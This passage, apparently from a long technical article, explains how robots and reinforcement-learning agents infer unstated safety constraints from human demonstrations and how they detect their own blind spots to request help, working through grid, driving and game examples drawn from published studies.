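| Hand | 85% | 50% |
| E | 22% | 9.6% |
| D or F | 15% | 8.8% |
| A, B or C | not allowed, because the recordings use it | 0% |

Forbidding the cell with the hand explains the recordings best by far. It makes the three demonstrations about 300 times more probable.

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm then searches for the next prohibition, and stops when the fit improves by less than a set threshold. In the example, it would go on to forbid a harmless cell that the person had no need to enter. With the hand off limits, the route through D, E and F is as good as the recorded one, but nobody took it. Forbidding any one of those cells therefore raises the probability of the recorded route from 50% to 100%. On Scobee and Sastry's measure of fit, this is an improvement of 0.69, well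 above the threshold of 0.1 they chose for their experiments. If both sides of the table are equally good, three recordings will all go around the same side one time in four by chance.

A single recording through D, E and F would prevent this mistake, because every cell except the hand would appear in the data. Likewise, Scobee and Sastry found that more demonstrations lowered the share of false prohibitions in a larger grid. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred rules fitted the recordings closely, but many of the rules were false.

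The known reward does protect against some false rules, because the absence of a behaviour is evidence of a rule only if that behaviour would have increased the reward. In the same experiment, agents travelled from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the real system prohibited diagonal moves up and to the left. The algorithm did not infer that prohibition, because an agent heading for that goal would hardly ever move up and left even if it were allowed to.

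Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into cells one foot square. They first estimated a reward from people crossing the floor without the obstacle, then looked for constraints that would explain why people walked differently with it there. The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and marked three cells that were free.

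### How many rules fit the same recordings

The three recordings in the nine-cell example leave four cells unvisited: the hand, D, E and F. Any combination of them could be off limits, which gives 16 possible sets of rules. If the person always takes a shortest permitted route, the hand must be off limits, since she would otherwise have gone straight across. That leaves eight possible sets, and further recordings of the same route cannot rule out any of them.

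Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that if two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, we can't use the data to choose between them. Chou and colleagues accordingly promise to recover only a guaranteed part of the forbidden region. Uncertainty about the reward makes the constraints even harder to identify, because different pairs of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that methods in this field generally assume a known reward for this reason, then look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data.

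The preference for small sets of constraints is necessary because, if an algorithm may forbid any combination of states and actions, the likelihood is always highest when it forbids everything that does not appear in the recordings. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, and *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from their procedure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a version with an explicit penalty on the number of constraints. But the size of the penalty is a choice, and it determines how readily the algorithm treats an unvisited corner of the table as forbidden.

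Some methods do not settle on a single set of rules. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes SafeQIL, which computes Q-values that combine the expected task reward with an estimate of how safe each state is. When an unfamiliar step offers a high reward, SafeQIL weighs that reward against the risk that the step is unsafe.

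Demonstrations of other tasks can reduce the ambiguity more directly. Suppose the person also carries a cup from B to E, and goes through A, the start and D to avoid the hand. This recording shows that D and E are safe, which cuts the eight remaining sets to two. It also gives a second instance of a detour around the hand. Kim and colleagues built a method on this idea, for rules that hold whatever the task, such as not breaking plates in a kitchen. The computation alternates between two steps:

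1. For each task, it trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current estimate of the constraint.
2. It looks for the constraint that best separates what these policies do from what the demonstrators did, averaged over the tasks.

If the trained policies exploit a state that the demonstrators avoid, that state becomes forbidden. Kim and colleagues warn that when the demonstrations cover only one task, this can forbid everything the expert did not do. Demonstrations of several tasks make this less likely because they cover more of the state space.

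Identifying the constraint exactly would take far more data. Kim and colleagues prove that the constraint is unique, apart from its scale, if there are as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of state and action. Each policy must also reach the constraint's limit, and none may be a mixture of the others. The nine-cell table with four moves would need 36 such policies, and a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves would need 648. Kim and colleagues therefore aim for a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and is about as safe, and they regard exact recovery of the constraint as a distraction in realistic problems.

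Three papers from 2025 apply these ideas. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the multi-task method to train a safety filter. *ILCL* (2025) learns rules in temporal logic, a formal language for the order and timing of events, so a rule can require one action to come before another. It tests these rules by training new policies in environments the demonstrations did not include. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) returns to the argument about trajectories that score better than the demonstration on the task objective. It simulates random inputs, keeps the runs that score better, and looks for constraints that permit every recorded step and rule out at least one step of each of those runs.

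Many earlier methods need either an exact model of how the robot moves or data from policies that sometimes break the rule. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, try to avoid both requirements. Their method, CF-KKT, learns an approximate model of the robot's motion from the demonstrations, then makes small random changes to short stretches of the expert's actions and predicts the outcome. If a changed version is predicted to earn more reward, including later reward, CF-KKT labels it as forbidden.

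Under ideal conditions the labels are correct. If the expert's run is the best one possible under the rule, any altered stretch that earns more must break the rule in at least one step, because otherwise the expert could have taken it and done better. CF-KKT cannot identify which steps break the rule, so it raises the constraint value averaged over the whole stretch.

Across four simulated mazes, the forbidden region that CF-KKT inferred overlapped with the true one by 0.707 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received data from runs that might break the rule, reached 0.425. Robots that planned with CF-KKT's maps still spent 4% to 9% of their time in forbidden areas. Imprecise steering caused some of this, since a planner with the true map spent up to 6% of its time there.

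CF-KKT improves learning from safe data more than learning from small amounts of data, as its locomotion tests used 50,000 recorded steps. When Zhang, Chou and Chiu gave a related method the form of the rule, leaving only one number to find, a single demonstration was enough in most cases. For one simulated robot, the method placed a barrier at −2.98, close to its true position of −3. For another robot, whose barrier was also at −3, it estimated −2.05, an error that would close off a large area of free space.

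### When demonstrators break the rule

Scobee and Sastry's method requires every recording to obey the rule it is meant to infer. If the person enters a forbidden cell in one run out of a hundred, the algorithm can no longer forbid that cell, even if the other 99 runs avoid it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later methods should allow for rules that people usually but not always follow. Until then, somebody has to remove the runs that break the rule, which requires already knowing the rule.

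Kim and colleagues' single-task method permits violations up to the expert's own level. A learner trained on a person who passes over someone's hand in one run out of 20 may do so about as often. That is a fair definition of being as safe as the demonstrator, but few people would accept it as a rule for a robot working near a person's hand.

If everyone breaks the rule in the same way, these methods cannot recover it. For example, if people in an office routinely reached across each other, the recordings would show no detours, and the most probable explanation would be that there is no constraint.

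### The same grid with opposite results

LfCD-GRIP and constraint learning lead to contradictory conclusions from the same recordings. In the nine-cell example, constraint learning forbids the cell with the hand first, while LfCD-GRIP would discover it as a shortcut. The start is four steps from the goal along the demonstrated path. Suppose the robot happens to move straight across while practising with LfCD-GRIP. Both ends of this run are demonstrated states, so they serve as anchors, and the method interpolates between them. The cell with the hand gets the value of a state two steps from the goal, 0.95², or about 0.90. The robot therefore earns a reward for moving over the hand, and it earns the full amount sooner than on the detour because the route is shorter.

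Speed limits raise the same problem. Li and colleagues say that their capped demonstrations imitate situations where engineers restrict the controls "for safety and reliability". In the maze, every action LfCD-GRIP took exceeded that cap. They count this as evidence that the method works, which is right for a point moving through a simulated maze. But if someone had set the cap to protect people near the robot, the same behaviour would be a serious failure, even though the demonstrations would look exactly the same.

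Constraint learning makes the opposite error with the joystick. The grid calculation above included only moves that the joystick can make. Suppose that the model also allows diagonal moves, as an engineer would assume for a robot that can make them, and that the hand is already off limits. Eight routes now take at most four steps, and the quickest takes two. The recorded four-step route has a probability of only 3.6%. A rule against diagonal moves would raise this to 50%, making three such recordings about 2,600 times more probable. The algorithm would adopt the rule with great confidence, although the recordings lack diagonal moves only because the cheap joystick cannot make them.

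More tasks do not help, since the person uses the same joystick for all of them and the apparent rule holds every time. Kim and colleagues describe their target as "highly rewarding behavior that the expert could have taken but chose not to", but the method cannot check whether the expert could have taken it. CF-KKT has the same weakness, because its labels are correct only if the expert's run was the best one available to the robot. It would label a faster diagonal path through empty space as forbidden.

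Scobee and Sastry explicitly call both legal and physical limits constraints. In their example, a car's data has no speeds above 100 km/h because of a legal limit, and no accelerations above 4 m/s² because the engine cannot produce them. Treating the two alike does no harm if the aim is to predict what that car will do, but it would if an engineer copied the constraints to a car with a stronger engine.

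A learned rule that is about safety can also reflect the physical limits of the demonstrator's system. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, even in the ideal case, constraint learning recovers the set of states from which that system can no longer avoid failure, rather than the smaller set where failure has already happened. A safe demonstrator never enters either set, so the recordings give no way to distinguish the two.

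Suppose an arm moves towards the hand at half a metre per second and can slow down by 2.5 metres per second every second. It needs 5 centimetres to stop, so at that speed it must stay at least 5 centimetres away. An arm with weaker brakes, which can slow down by only 1 metre per second every second, needs 12.5 centimetres. If it follows the first arm's rule, it could be moving at the same speed 8 centimetres from the hand and be unable to stop in time. The weaker arm's rule would be safe for the first arm but needlessly strict.

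In the example with the cups, a robot that keeps the joystick's apparent rule takes longer to move a cup, but one that drops the rule about the hand may injure someone. Avoiding anything absent from the demonstrations is therefore a sensible default for that arm. The same default would be dangerous in a car that has to brake harder than anyone did in the recordings.

### Evidence that would separate the cases

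A description of the controls resolves much of the conflict. If the log includes the commands the joystick could send, an algorithm can calculate the probability of the recordings using only routes the person could have produced. The first grid calculation did this. It gave strong evidence against passing over the hand, but it could not produce a rule about diagonals because she had no diagonal moves to reject. Engineers could then give the robot its full range of movement while keeping the hand off limits. The robot would reach the goal through B in two diagonal steps, if cutting the corner leaves enough room.

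When no such description exists, changing one condition at a time can serve the same purpose. If the person begins to move diagonally when she repeats the task with a controller that moves freely, the old controller had prevented it. If she moves straight across once the bystander has left, she made the detour to avoid the hand. Scobee and Sastry made the second kind of comparison in their obstacle experiment, because they first recorded people on the empty floor.

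A few well-chosen demonstrations can also be more informative than many ordinary ones. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm for obtaining demonstrations that are likely to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. On the small table, it would be useful to ask the person to carry a cup from D to F. If she goes through E, that cell is safe. If she takes the long way round, there is much more reason to suspect that E is forbidden.

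The actions of other participants may also reveal a limit. Ye and colleagues study two robots that carry an object together, where one has a fault such as a joint that moves too slowly. The healthy robot compensates, which can make the fault hard to see in the object's motion, but its actions show signs of the fault. Their method predicts how both robots would behave under each possible fault and compares the predictions with what the robots did. After one demonstration with two fixed arms, the error in the inferred limits was 0.031, compared with 0.068 when the method used only the faulty robot's actions.

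The estimates were good enough for a new partner to plan with. In a new task with obstacles, the fixed arms succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 89% when the planner knew the true limits. Policies cloned from the demonstrations never succeeded. The tests were simulated, with known goals and a fixed list of possible faults, and the demonstrators were programs, which are easier to predict than a person working around a stiff joystick or a colleague's reach.

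None of this fully settles the case of a speed cap. The controller's log would show that the person could not go faster, and a session without the cap would probably show that she wanted to. Both findings would suggest that the cap was a handicap, even if an engineer set it to protect people nearby. Whoever chose the setting knows the reason for it, but a data set can include that reason only if that person writes it down with the recordings.

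## Using human feedback to find an agent's blind spots

A demonstration can also test an agent that already has a policy. Where the person acts differently from how the agent would have, the agent may be about to make a mistake. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) used such comparisons, along with direct corrections, to predict where an agent trained in a simulator would fail in the real world. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) extended the method and tested some of its assumptions.

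Unlike the car in the highway example, this one cannot tell an ambulance from a large white car, so no demonstration can teach it when to pull over. It can still learn that it sometimes makes mistakes around large white vehicles, and ask for help when it encounters one.

### One bad case is enough

The definition uses two descriptions of the same moment. The real state, s_real, includes everything that matters, and the simulator state, s_sim, includes only what the agent can perceive. Many real states can therefore correspond to one simulator state. A function A(s_real, a) equals 0 if action a is acceptable in that real state and 1 if it is not. If π_sim is the policy the agent learned in the simulator, then s_sim is a blind spot if

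A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1 for at least one s_real that looks like s_sim to the agent

The words "at least one" make this a strict definition. If one large white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance, the state is a blind spot, even though driving on is right the other 999 times. That makes sense when the rare error is a disaster. But the definition doesn't account for how rare the error is, so an agent that asks for help in every blind spot may ask unnecessarily 999 times out of a thousand.

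### Missed ambulances and false alarms

A person watching the car bases her judgement on the real state, including whether a vehicle is an ambulance, but the car can only record that judgement under "large white vehicle". Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the resulting errors state-representation noise. Suppose 5% of the real states that look like this contain an ambulance, and the car collects 20 independent observations. The chance that all 20 are judged acceptable is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 independent observations, and 20 camera images of the same white car amount to little more than one.

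Because this noise works in only one direction, a single unacceptable label confirms a blind spot, provided that the person was judging the agent's own action, while no number of acceptable labels can fully rule one out.

When a person demonstrates a task, the agent compares her action with the one it would have taken and records any difference as unacceptable, even though she has not judged its choice. This adds action-mismatch noise. Suppose the road is empty, staying in the middle lane has a Q-value of 20, and moving right has a Q-value of 19.8. Both actions are acceptable to anyone who tolerates a loss of one point. If the agent would stay and the person moves right, the agent records an error that it did not make. If she moves right half the time, there is a 97% chance that five observations will include at least one such false alarm. An agent that treated every mismatch as proof of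 an error would ask for help on empty roads.

Random errors have a similar effect. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) describes an observer program that tracks how a simulated colour-blind agent collects green objects and avoids red ones, and infers what the agent cannot see. When the agent's actions were very noisy (30%), the observer mistook the noise for additional blind spots unless its model included a term for random error.

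### Combining contradictory labels

Each state the agent has visited now has a list of labels marking its actions there as acceptable or unacceptable. A majority vote would miss most blind spots. As Matheson explains, if an agent acts acceptably nine times out of ten in the ambulance state, a majority vote would count that state as safe.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead used a method from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it for patient records, where the true answer to a question may never become available. The method estimates both how reliable the labels are and what the true answers probably are. It does this by expectation maximisation, which alternates between the two estimates, using each to improve the other, until they stop changing.

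In a small invented example of one round, a demonstrator visits each of four states ten times, and the agent counts how often her action differs from its own.

| State | Matches | Mismatches | Starting chance of a blind spot | After one round | When the values settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| B | 9 | 1 | 10% | 6% | 19% |
| C | 6 | 4 | 40% | 50% | over 99% |
| D | 6 | 4 | 40% | 50% | over 99% |

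The starting values are simply the shares of mismatches. Their average, 22.5%, is the first estimate of how common blind spots are. The algorithm then estimates how often a blind spot produces a mismatch, counting each state in proportion to its chance of being one:

(0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 4) / (0.9 × 10) ≈ 0.37

The same calculation for safe states gives 0.18. With these figures, the algorithm goes back to state C and compares two explanations of its six matches and four mismatches:

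- Blind spot: 0.225 × 0.37⁴ × 0.63⁶ ≈ 0.00026
- Safe: 0.775 × 0.18⁴ × 0.82⁶ ≈ 0.00026

They are about equally likely, so the chance that C is a blind spot rises from 40% to 50%. Further rounds raise it above 99%, whereas a majority vote would have labeled all four states safe.

The algorithm has separated states with many mismatches from states with few, but this does not always separate dangerous states from safe ones. If C and D are stretches of road with two equally good lanes, the algorithm has flagged both with high confidence even though neither is dangerous.

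When the person judges the agent's own action, Ramakrishnan and colleagues add a constraint that safe states never receive an unacceptable label. A single unacceptable label then shows for certain that a state is a blind spot, and acceptable labels are weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose 10% of states are blind spots, and in each of these an ambulance makes the agent's action unacceptable 5% of the time. Twenty acceptable labels for one state then lower the chance that it is a blind spot from 10% to about 4%.

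Later work supports using Dawid and Skene's method for labels of this kind. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), which combined three to seven votes per item, the method beat majority voting by six to seven percentage points, and by about nine to eleven when voters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. Labels have the same bias when blind spots are mostly labeled acceptable. However, those votes came from different annotators, each with their own error rates. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use one set of error rates for every state, although a state with ambulances 5% of the time and one with ambulances half the time will produce very different labels. The method also assumes that labels are independent once the true answer is fixed, which the review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies as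 its key assumption. Labels from successive moments of one drive can easily violate it.

### From labels to a request for help

The agent will also encounter states without labels, so the next step is to train a classifier on the features the agent can observe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They gave more weight in training to states with more certain labels.

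Blind spots are rare, so a classifier that labels every state safe would be right most of the time. To keep the classifier from learning to do this, the program repeats the blind-spot examples until there are as many of them as safe ones. But the classifier then overestimates risk, because half of its training examples are blind spots. If the true share is 5%, a state with a 5% risk will get an estimate of about 50%.

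The program corrects for this with a threshold. It sets aside 30% of the data before the repetition, then chooses the threshold so that the share of these states it flags matches the share of blind spots estimated in the aggregation step. An error in that estimate therefore directly affects how often the agent asks for help.

When deployed, the agent follows its simulator policy until it reaches a state above the threshold. It then queries the oracle for the best action, takes that action, and returns to that policy.

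### Tests on two games

In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit. The simulator contains only good fruit. In the version that stands in for the real world, bad fruit sometimes falls on the right-hand side, and the agent loses 100 points if it is directly underneath. The agent can observe the fruit's position but not its type.

In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes and earns small rewards in the simulator for flying high. The "real" version adds copper pipes, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high around them, but it cannot distinguish them from steel pipes.

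The oracle was a program trained in the "real" version of each game. To judge an action, it compared the action's Q-value with that of the best action. A strict oracle accepted only the best action. A lenient oracle rejected an action only if its Q-value gap was among the largest 5% of all possible gaps in Catcher, or the largest 30% in FlappyBird.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared five ways of collecting labels. In two, the program picked states at random. Nobody could do this on a real road, but it shows what unbiased data would achieve. In ordinary demonstrations, the oracle played and the agent recorded whether its own action matched the oracle's. In reviewed demonstrations, the oracle also went back over each mismatch afterwards and said whether the agent's action would have been acceptable. In corrections, the agent played and the oracle stopped it whenever it was about to do something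 unacceptable.

The table gives scores for finding blind spots in Catcher among states that did not appear in the feedback. The F1 score combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that are flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| Feedback | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, actions compared | 0.993 | 0.833 |
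| Ordinary demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |

The method coped well with both kinds of noise when the states were random. Scores roughly halved when the states came from someone playing the game, even with a strict oracle and no ambiguity about mismatches. The method's main weakness is therefore its dependence on which states the feedback covers. With a lenient oracle, corrections did clearly better than demonstrations because the oracle let the agent continue until it got close to real danger.

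A good map should also lead to better play. In FlappyBird, the agent earned the following average rewards when it used its map to decide when to ask for help.

| Feedback | Reward, strict | Steps with a request, strict | Reward, lenient | Steps with a request, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |
| Never ask | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Ordinary demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
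| Reviewed demonstrations | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |

With a lenient oracle, an agent that learned from corrections recovered 58% of the reward it would lose by never asking for help, and it asked in one step out of seven. An agent that learned from ordinary demonstrations recovered 39% and asked more often. Reviewed demonstrations had the more accurate labels but led to a lower reward than never asking.

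Ramakrishnan and colleagues give no error bars for these rewards. A strict oracle rejects nearly every mismatch anyway, so the review should have changed little in that case, yet the two kinds of demonstration differ by 47 points. Some of that difference may come from the aggregation step, which uses the extra constraint only for reviewed labels. The 57 points by which reviewed demonstrations trailed never asking may therefore not mean much, but the 248 points by which they trailed corrections are much harder to dismiss.

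### How accurate labels led the agent into danger

A skilled player flies low well before reaching a copper pipe. At that distance, the agent's choice to fly high is not yet a serious error, so a lenient reviewer accepts it. The agent learns to treat these early states as safe, so it climbs without asking for help. It then reaches heights where every action that keeps it up is dangerous, and it has no labels for them because the demonstrator never flew there.

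The same thing happened in Catcher. The demonstrator moved away from bad fruit, while the agent would have moved towards it. The reviewer accepted both moves while the fruit was still far off. The agent went closer to the fruit, into a region that no demonstration had reached.

Ordinary demonstrations avoided the worst of this by accident. Without the review, every early mismatch still counted as a possible error, so the agent asked for help while it was far from the danger, and the oracle steered it away. Most of those early warnings were false by the oracle's standard, but they were useful because they kept the agent within the states the demonstrator knew.

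The driver on roads without trucks creates this gap by choosing where she drives. The player in Catcher had access to the whole game but left a similar gap by playing well. More demonstrations from the same player would not fill it. Corrections, like DAgger, label the states the agent's own policy reaches.

Research on robots has found the same advantage for corrections when the aim is to improve the policy itself. *RaC* (2025) reports that collecting more expert demonstrations still leaves too few examples of failure states, so it adds recordings in which an operator recovers from a failure and completes the task. *RoboPocket* (2026), which shows users on a phone where the policy is likely to fail, made data collection up to twice as efficient across four tasks. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), robots trained on targeted interventions did better over seven tasks than robots given additional complete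 demonstrations. When control switched automatically between operator and policy, the interventions took about 74% less additional recorded control time.

Corrections take more work from the supervisor, who has to watch the agent constantly and be ready to intervene. A good supervisor also stops the agent before it reaches the most dangerous states, so those states get no labels either. For this reason, corrections led to worse performance than ordinary demonstrations in Catcher with a lenient oracle. The agent sometimes started a game already close to a bad fruit and had not learned to move away.

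### What the 2020 version added

The journal version addresses the gap in corrections by also marking states that the agent would have reached after a rejected action. The program uses the correction data to estimate how the agent's actions change the state. When the oracle rejects an action, the program predicts the next few states and marks them as unacceptable too. Some of these may be safe, so the agent becomes slightly more cautious than necessary. In Catcher, the agent's reward came close to what it achieved after a test that let it make all its mistakes without interruption, which would be unacceptable with a real car. In FlappyBird, the reward also moved closer to that of always asking.

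Filling the gap in demonstrations requires new data. Ramakrishnan and colleagues kept a fixed set of demonstrations, with 250 labels in Catcher and 1,000 in FlappyBird, and added increasing amounts of correction data. In both games, the agent earned more reward than with demonstrations alone. A short supervised session can therefore repair an existing set of demonstrations.

They also replaced the perfect demonstrator with one that chose at random among the acceptable actions. This created many more mismatches, but the agent became better at recognising blind spots in Catcher. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random blind spot above a random safe state, rose from 0.6 to 0.96. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

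The improvement came from the aggregation step. The perfect demonstrator's actions always matched the agent's in safe states on the left of the screen, but sometimes differed harmlessly in safe states on the right. The algorithm can form only two groups, so it put the safe states on the left in one and everything else, including the blind spots, in the other. The variable demonstrator produced some mismatches in every safe state. This made the safe states resemble each other, and the blind spots stood out because they had far more mismatches.

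| Demonstrator | Agent's simulator policy | Accuracy of aggregation | Reward | Steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 48% | 44.9 | 29% |
| Variable | Optimal | 93% | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Suboptimal | 39% | 53.9 | 51% |
| Variable | Suboptimal | 94% | 17.7 | 9% |

Relaxing the assumption of optimality improved the recognition of blind spots, but the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7 when only the demonstrator changed. The claim in the abstract that it "helped our models to perform better" is therefore true only of recognition. With the new demonstrator, the aggregation step underestimated how common blind spots were, so the threshold was too high and the agent asked too rarely. The agent with the best reward asked at every second step, partly because it mistook many safe states for blind spots. The worse simulator policy also happened to suit the game, because an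 agent that is bad at catching fruit is less likely to end up under a bad one.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues got a better result by using a third of the labels for optimal demonstrations, to estimate how common blind spots are, and the rest for variable demonstrations, to locate the blind spots. But the variable demonstrator had several good habits and never did anything unacceptable, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a person has a bad habit.

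### From a trained program to a person

The method can only generalise if blind spots correlate with something the agent can see. In Catcher they do, because bad fruit falls only on the right and the agent knows where the fruit is. On the road, a vehicle's large size and white paint may suggest that it is an ambulance. If bad fruit could fall anywhere, the agent could not tell risky states from safe ones, and the only safe rule would be to ask each time.

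Each state also needs several labels, which is practical in a small game but not with camera images that never repeat exactly. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest grouping similar states. The method would also have to use less feedback, since the comparison of demonstrators used 50,000 labels, which would take a person almost 14 hours at one label per second.

The oracle also reacted to each unacceptable action immediately, unlike people. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. They took over when the robot had made no progress for a while, and its actions at those moments were about as good, relative to the best available, as its actions at other times. If drivers behave the same way, a person's silence is poor evidence that an action was acceptable, and an interruption does not identify the action that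 caused the problem. This study also used a trained program to rate the actions, so its findings on when people intervened are more reliable than its findings on how good the actions were.

People can also intervene too late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, noticed that their human supervisors sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes waited to see whether the agent would recover. Late interventions taught the agent less, because they showed it how to escape a crash but not how to avoid getting into danger. A delay also puts the labels in the wrong place on a map of blind spots. If a car starts to drift and the driver takes the wheel ten steps later, the step with the original error is labelled acceptable. Extending the warning forwards would move it even further from its cause. Zhu and colleagues instead ask the supervisor roughly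 how late each intervention was, and use the answers to estimate which earlier actions to penalise.

The assumption that the oracle is correct matters most in the constraint on reviewed demonstrations and corrections, because a single unacceptable label there makes a state a certain blind spot. Suppose a supervisor wrongly objects to one safe action in a hundred. After 50 labels per state, about 40% of the safe states would have at least one objection, and the agent would treat them all as blind spots. Accepting an unsafe action is a more dangerous error, especially if the supervisor always misjudges the same situation. The driver who is uneasy among trucks may make this error, and an agent that asks her for help there will follow her answer.

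## Sharing control with a human who also makes mistakes

When an agent asks for help in its blind spots, its safety depends on the answers it gets. In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent ask an oracle that was always right. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, the 2019 paper behind the highway example, no longer assumes that the helper is always right. The agent has never practised with ambulances, and the driver has never recorded herself driving among large trucks, so each sometimes needs the other to drive. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the simulator and a limited number of demonstrations to predict which of them should drive at any moment, before either has driven on the real road.

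In this version of the problem, the human and the machine can both perceive what matters. Ramakrishnan's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration*, attributes their errors to selective attention, since each acts on only some of the available features.

### One definition for two drivers

Let Q* be the Q-value under the best possible policy in the real world, and a* the best action. A state s is a blind spot for the agent if

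Q*(s, a*) − Q*(s, a_agent) > ε

and a blind spot for the human if the same holds with her action, a_human, in place of the agent's. In the earlier ambulance example, moving right had a Q-value of 19 and staying had one of −30. With a threshold of 10, an agent that stays has a blind spot there, because it gives up 49 points. A driver who moves right does not, and neither does one who brakes a little early and loses 2 points.

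These gaps are unknown for a real road, so the method instead uses Q-values from the simulator, a forecast of what the driver would do, and the disagreements between agent and driver in the demonstrations.

### Finding what the agent overlooked

In the driving experiment, 106 on/off features describe each state. Five give the car's lane, and 81 give the positions of the nearest cars, trucks and ambulances, with 27 for each type of vehicle. The other 20 describe trees, which represent the many details that differ between a simulator and a real road but don't affect how anyone should drive.

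The agent learned to drive using only some of these features. To find out which others it needs, the program takes the following steps:

1. It clones the driver's policy with logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight for predicting her next action. Features with non-zero weights are its estimate of what she pays attention to.
2. It adds these features to the ones the agent already uses and measures how accurately the combined set predicts her actions.
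3. It tries removing each of the driver's additional features in turn, retraining the model each time. If the best of these smaller sets is no less accurate than the original one, the program makes that removal permanent.
4. It repeats step 3 until every further removal would lower the accuracy.

The features that remain are the "missing features", which help predict the driver's actions but which the agent has been ignoring. On the highway, these should be the ambulance features.

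Step 3 removes features that duplicate information the agent already has. Suppose the agent measures the distance to the car ahead with a proximity sensor, while the driver's actions also correlate with a camera-based car detector. The camera feature is new to the agent but gives it no new information. If it stayed in the set, the program would treat every car ahead as something the agent had overlooked.

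Without feature selection, the trees would mislead the program. They are green in the simulator but red in the demonstration world and the real world, so the program would find red trees in every demonstration and associate them with the agent's errors. Since every real state also contains red trees, it would then predict an agent blind spot everywhere. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested a version without feature selection, it gave the human control all the time, even beside trucks. Cloning avoids this because the colour of the trees doesn't help to predict whether the driver will move left, move right or stay.

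However, this method selects features that predict the driver's actions, which are not necessarily the features that matter for safety. If one recorded state in 500 contains an ambulance, leaving ambulances out of the model reduces its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, a loss that may not be detectable in a small data set. Conversely, if a driver always changes lanes when she sees a speed-camera sign, the program would keep the sign as a feature because it predicts her actions well. Removing features one at a time can also discard some that matter only as a group. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report that enough features remained in their experiments.

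### Working out who was wrong

The program next labels each recorded state as safe or a blind spot, separately for the agent and for the human.

In the simulator, it assumes that the agent always acts optimally. The driver has never used the simulator, so the program forecasts her action with the cloned policy and checks how much worse it would be by the agent's own Q-values:

ΔQ(s) = Q(s, a_agent) − Q(s, predicted a_human)

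If ΔQ exceeds ε, the program labels the state a human blind spot. Suppose staying behind a truck is worth 20 points, but the cloned policy would pull out alongside it, which is worth −15. ΔQ is then 35, so the program marks the state as one where the driver should not be in control.

The program can't do this calculation for the demonstrations, because the agent never learned Q-values for roads with ambulances. The program has only the mismatches to go on, and either the human or the agent may be responsible for each one. It decides which by checking for a missing feature.

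| Data | Comparison | Label for the agent | Label for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Predicted human action is worse by more than ε | safe | blind spot |
| Simulator | Predicted human action is about as good or better | safe | safe |
| Demonstration | Same action | safe | safe |
| Demonstration | Different actions, missing feature present | blind spot | safe |
| Demonstration | Different actions, no missing feature present | safe | blind spot |

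If the driver pulls over with an ambulance behind her when the agent would not have, she was probably responding to something the agent ignores. If they disagree on a road with only ordinary cars, the agent has all the information it needs and is assumed to act optimally, so the program treats the mismatch as evidence of driver error.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues deliberately label random slips as blind spots too, although they are not blind spots in the strict sense. If the human driver's errors follow a pattern in the features, a classifier can learn it. If they don't follow a pattern, the labels still raise her estimated risk slightly across ordinary roads, which is enough to favour the agent wherever both could drive. But the published formula compares the agent with the cloned policy rather than with the recorded action. A clone that always predicts the most likely action would reproduce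 few random slips, so the formula, taken literally, would miss many of them.

The test for a missing feature shows whether the driver had new information, but not whether she used it well. It would count every lane change she made at a speed-camera sign against the agent, although the agent was right to ignore the signs. It would also count a sudden bad swerve against the agent if an ambulance was nearby.

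### How common each kind of blind spot is

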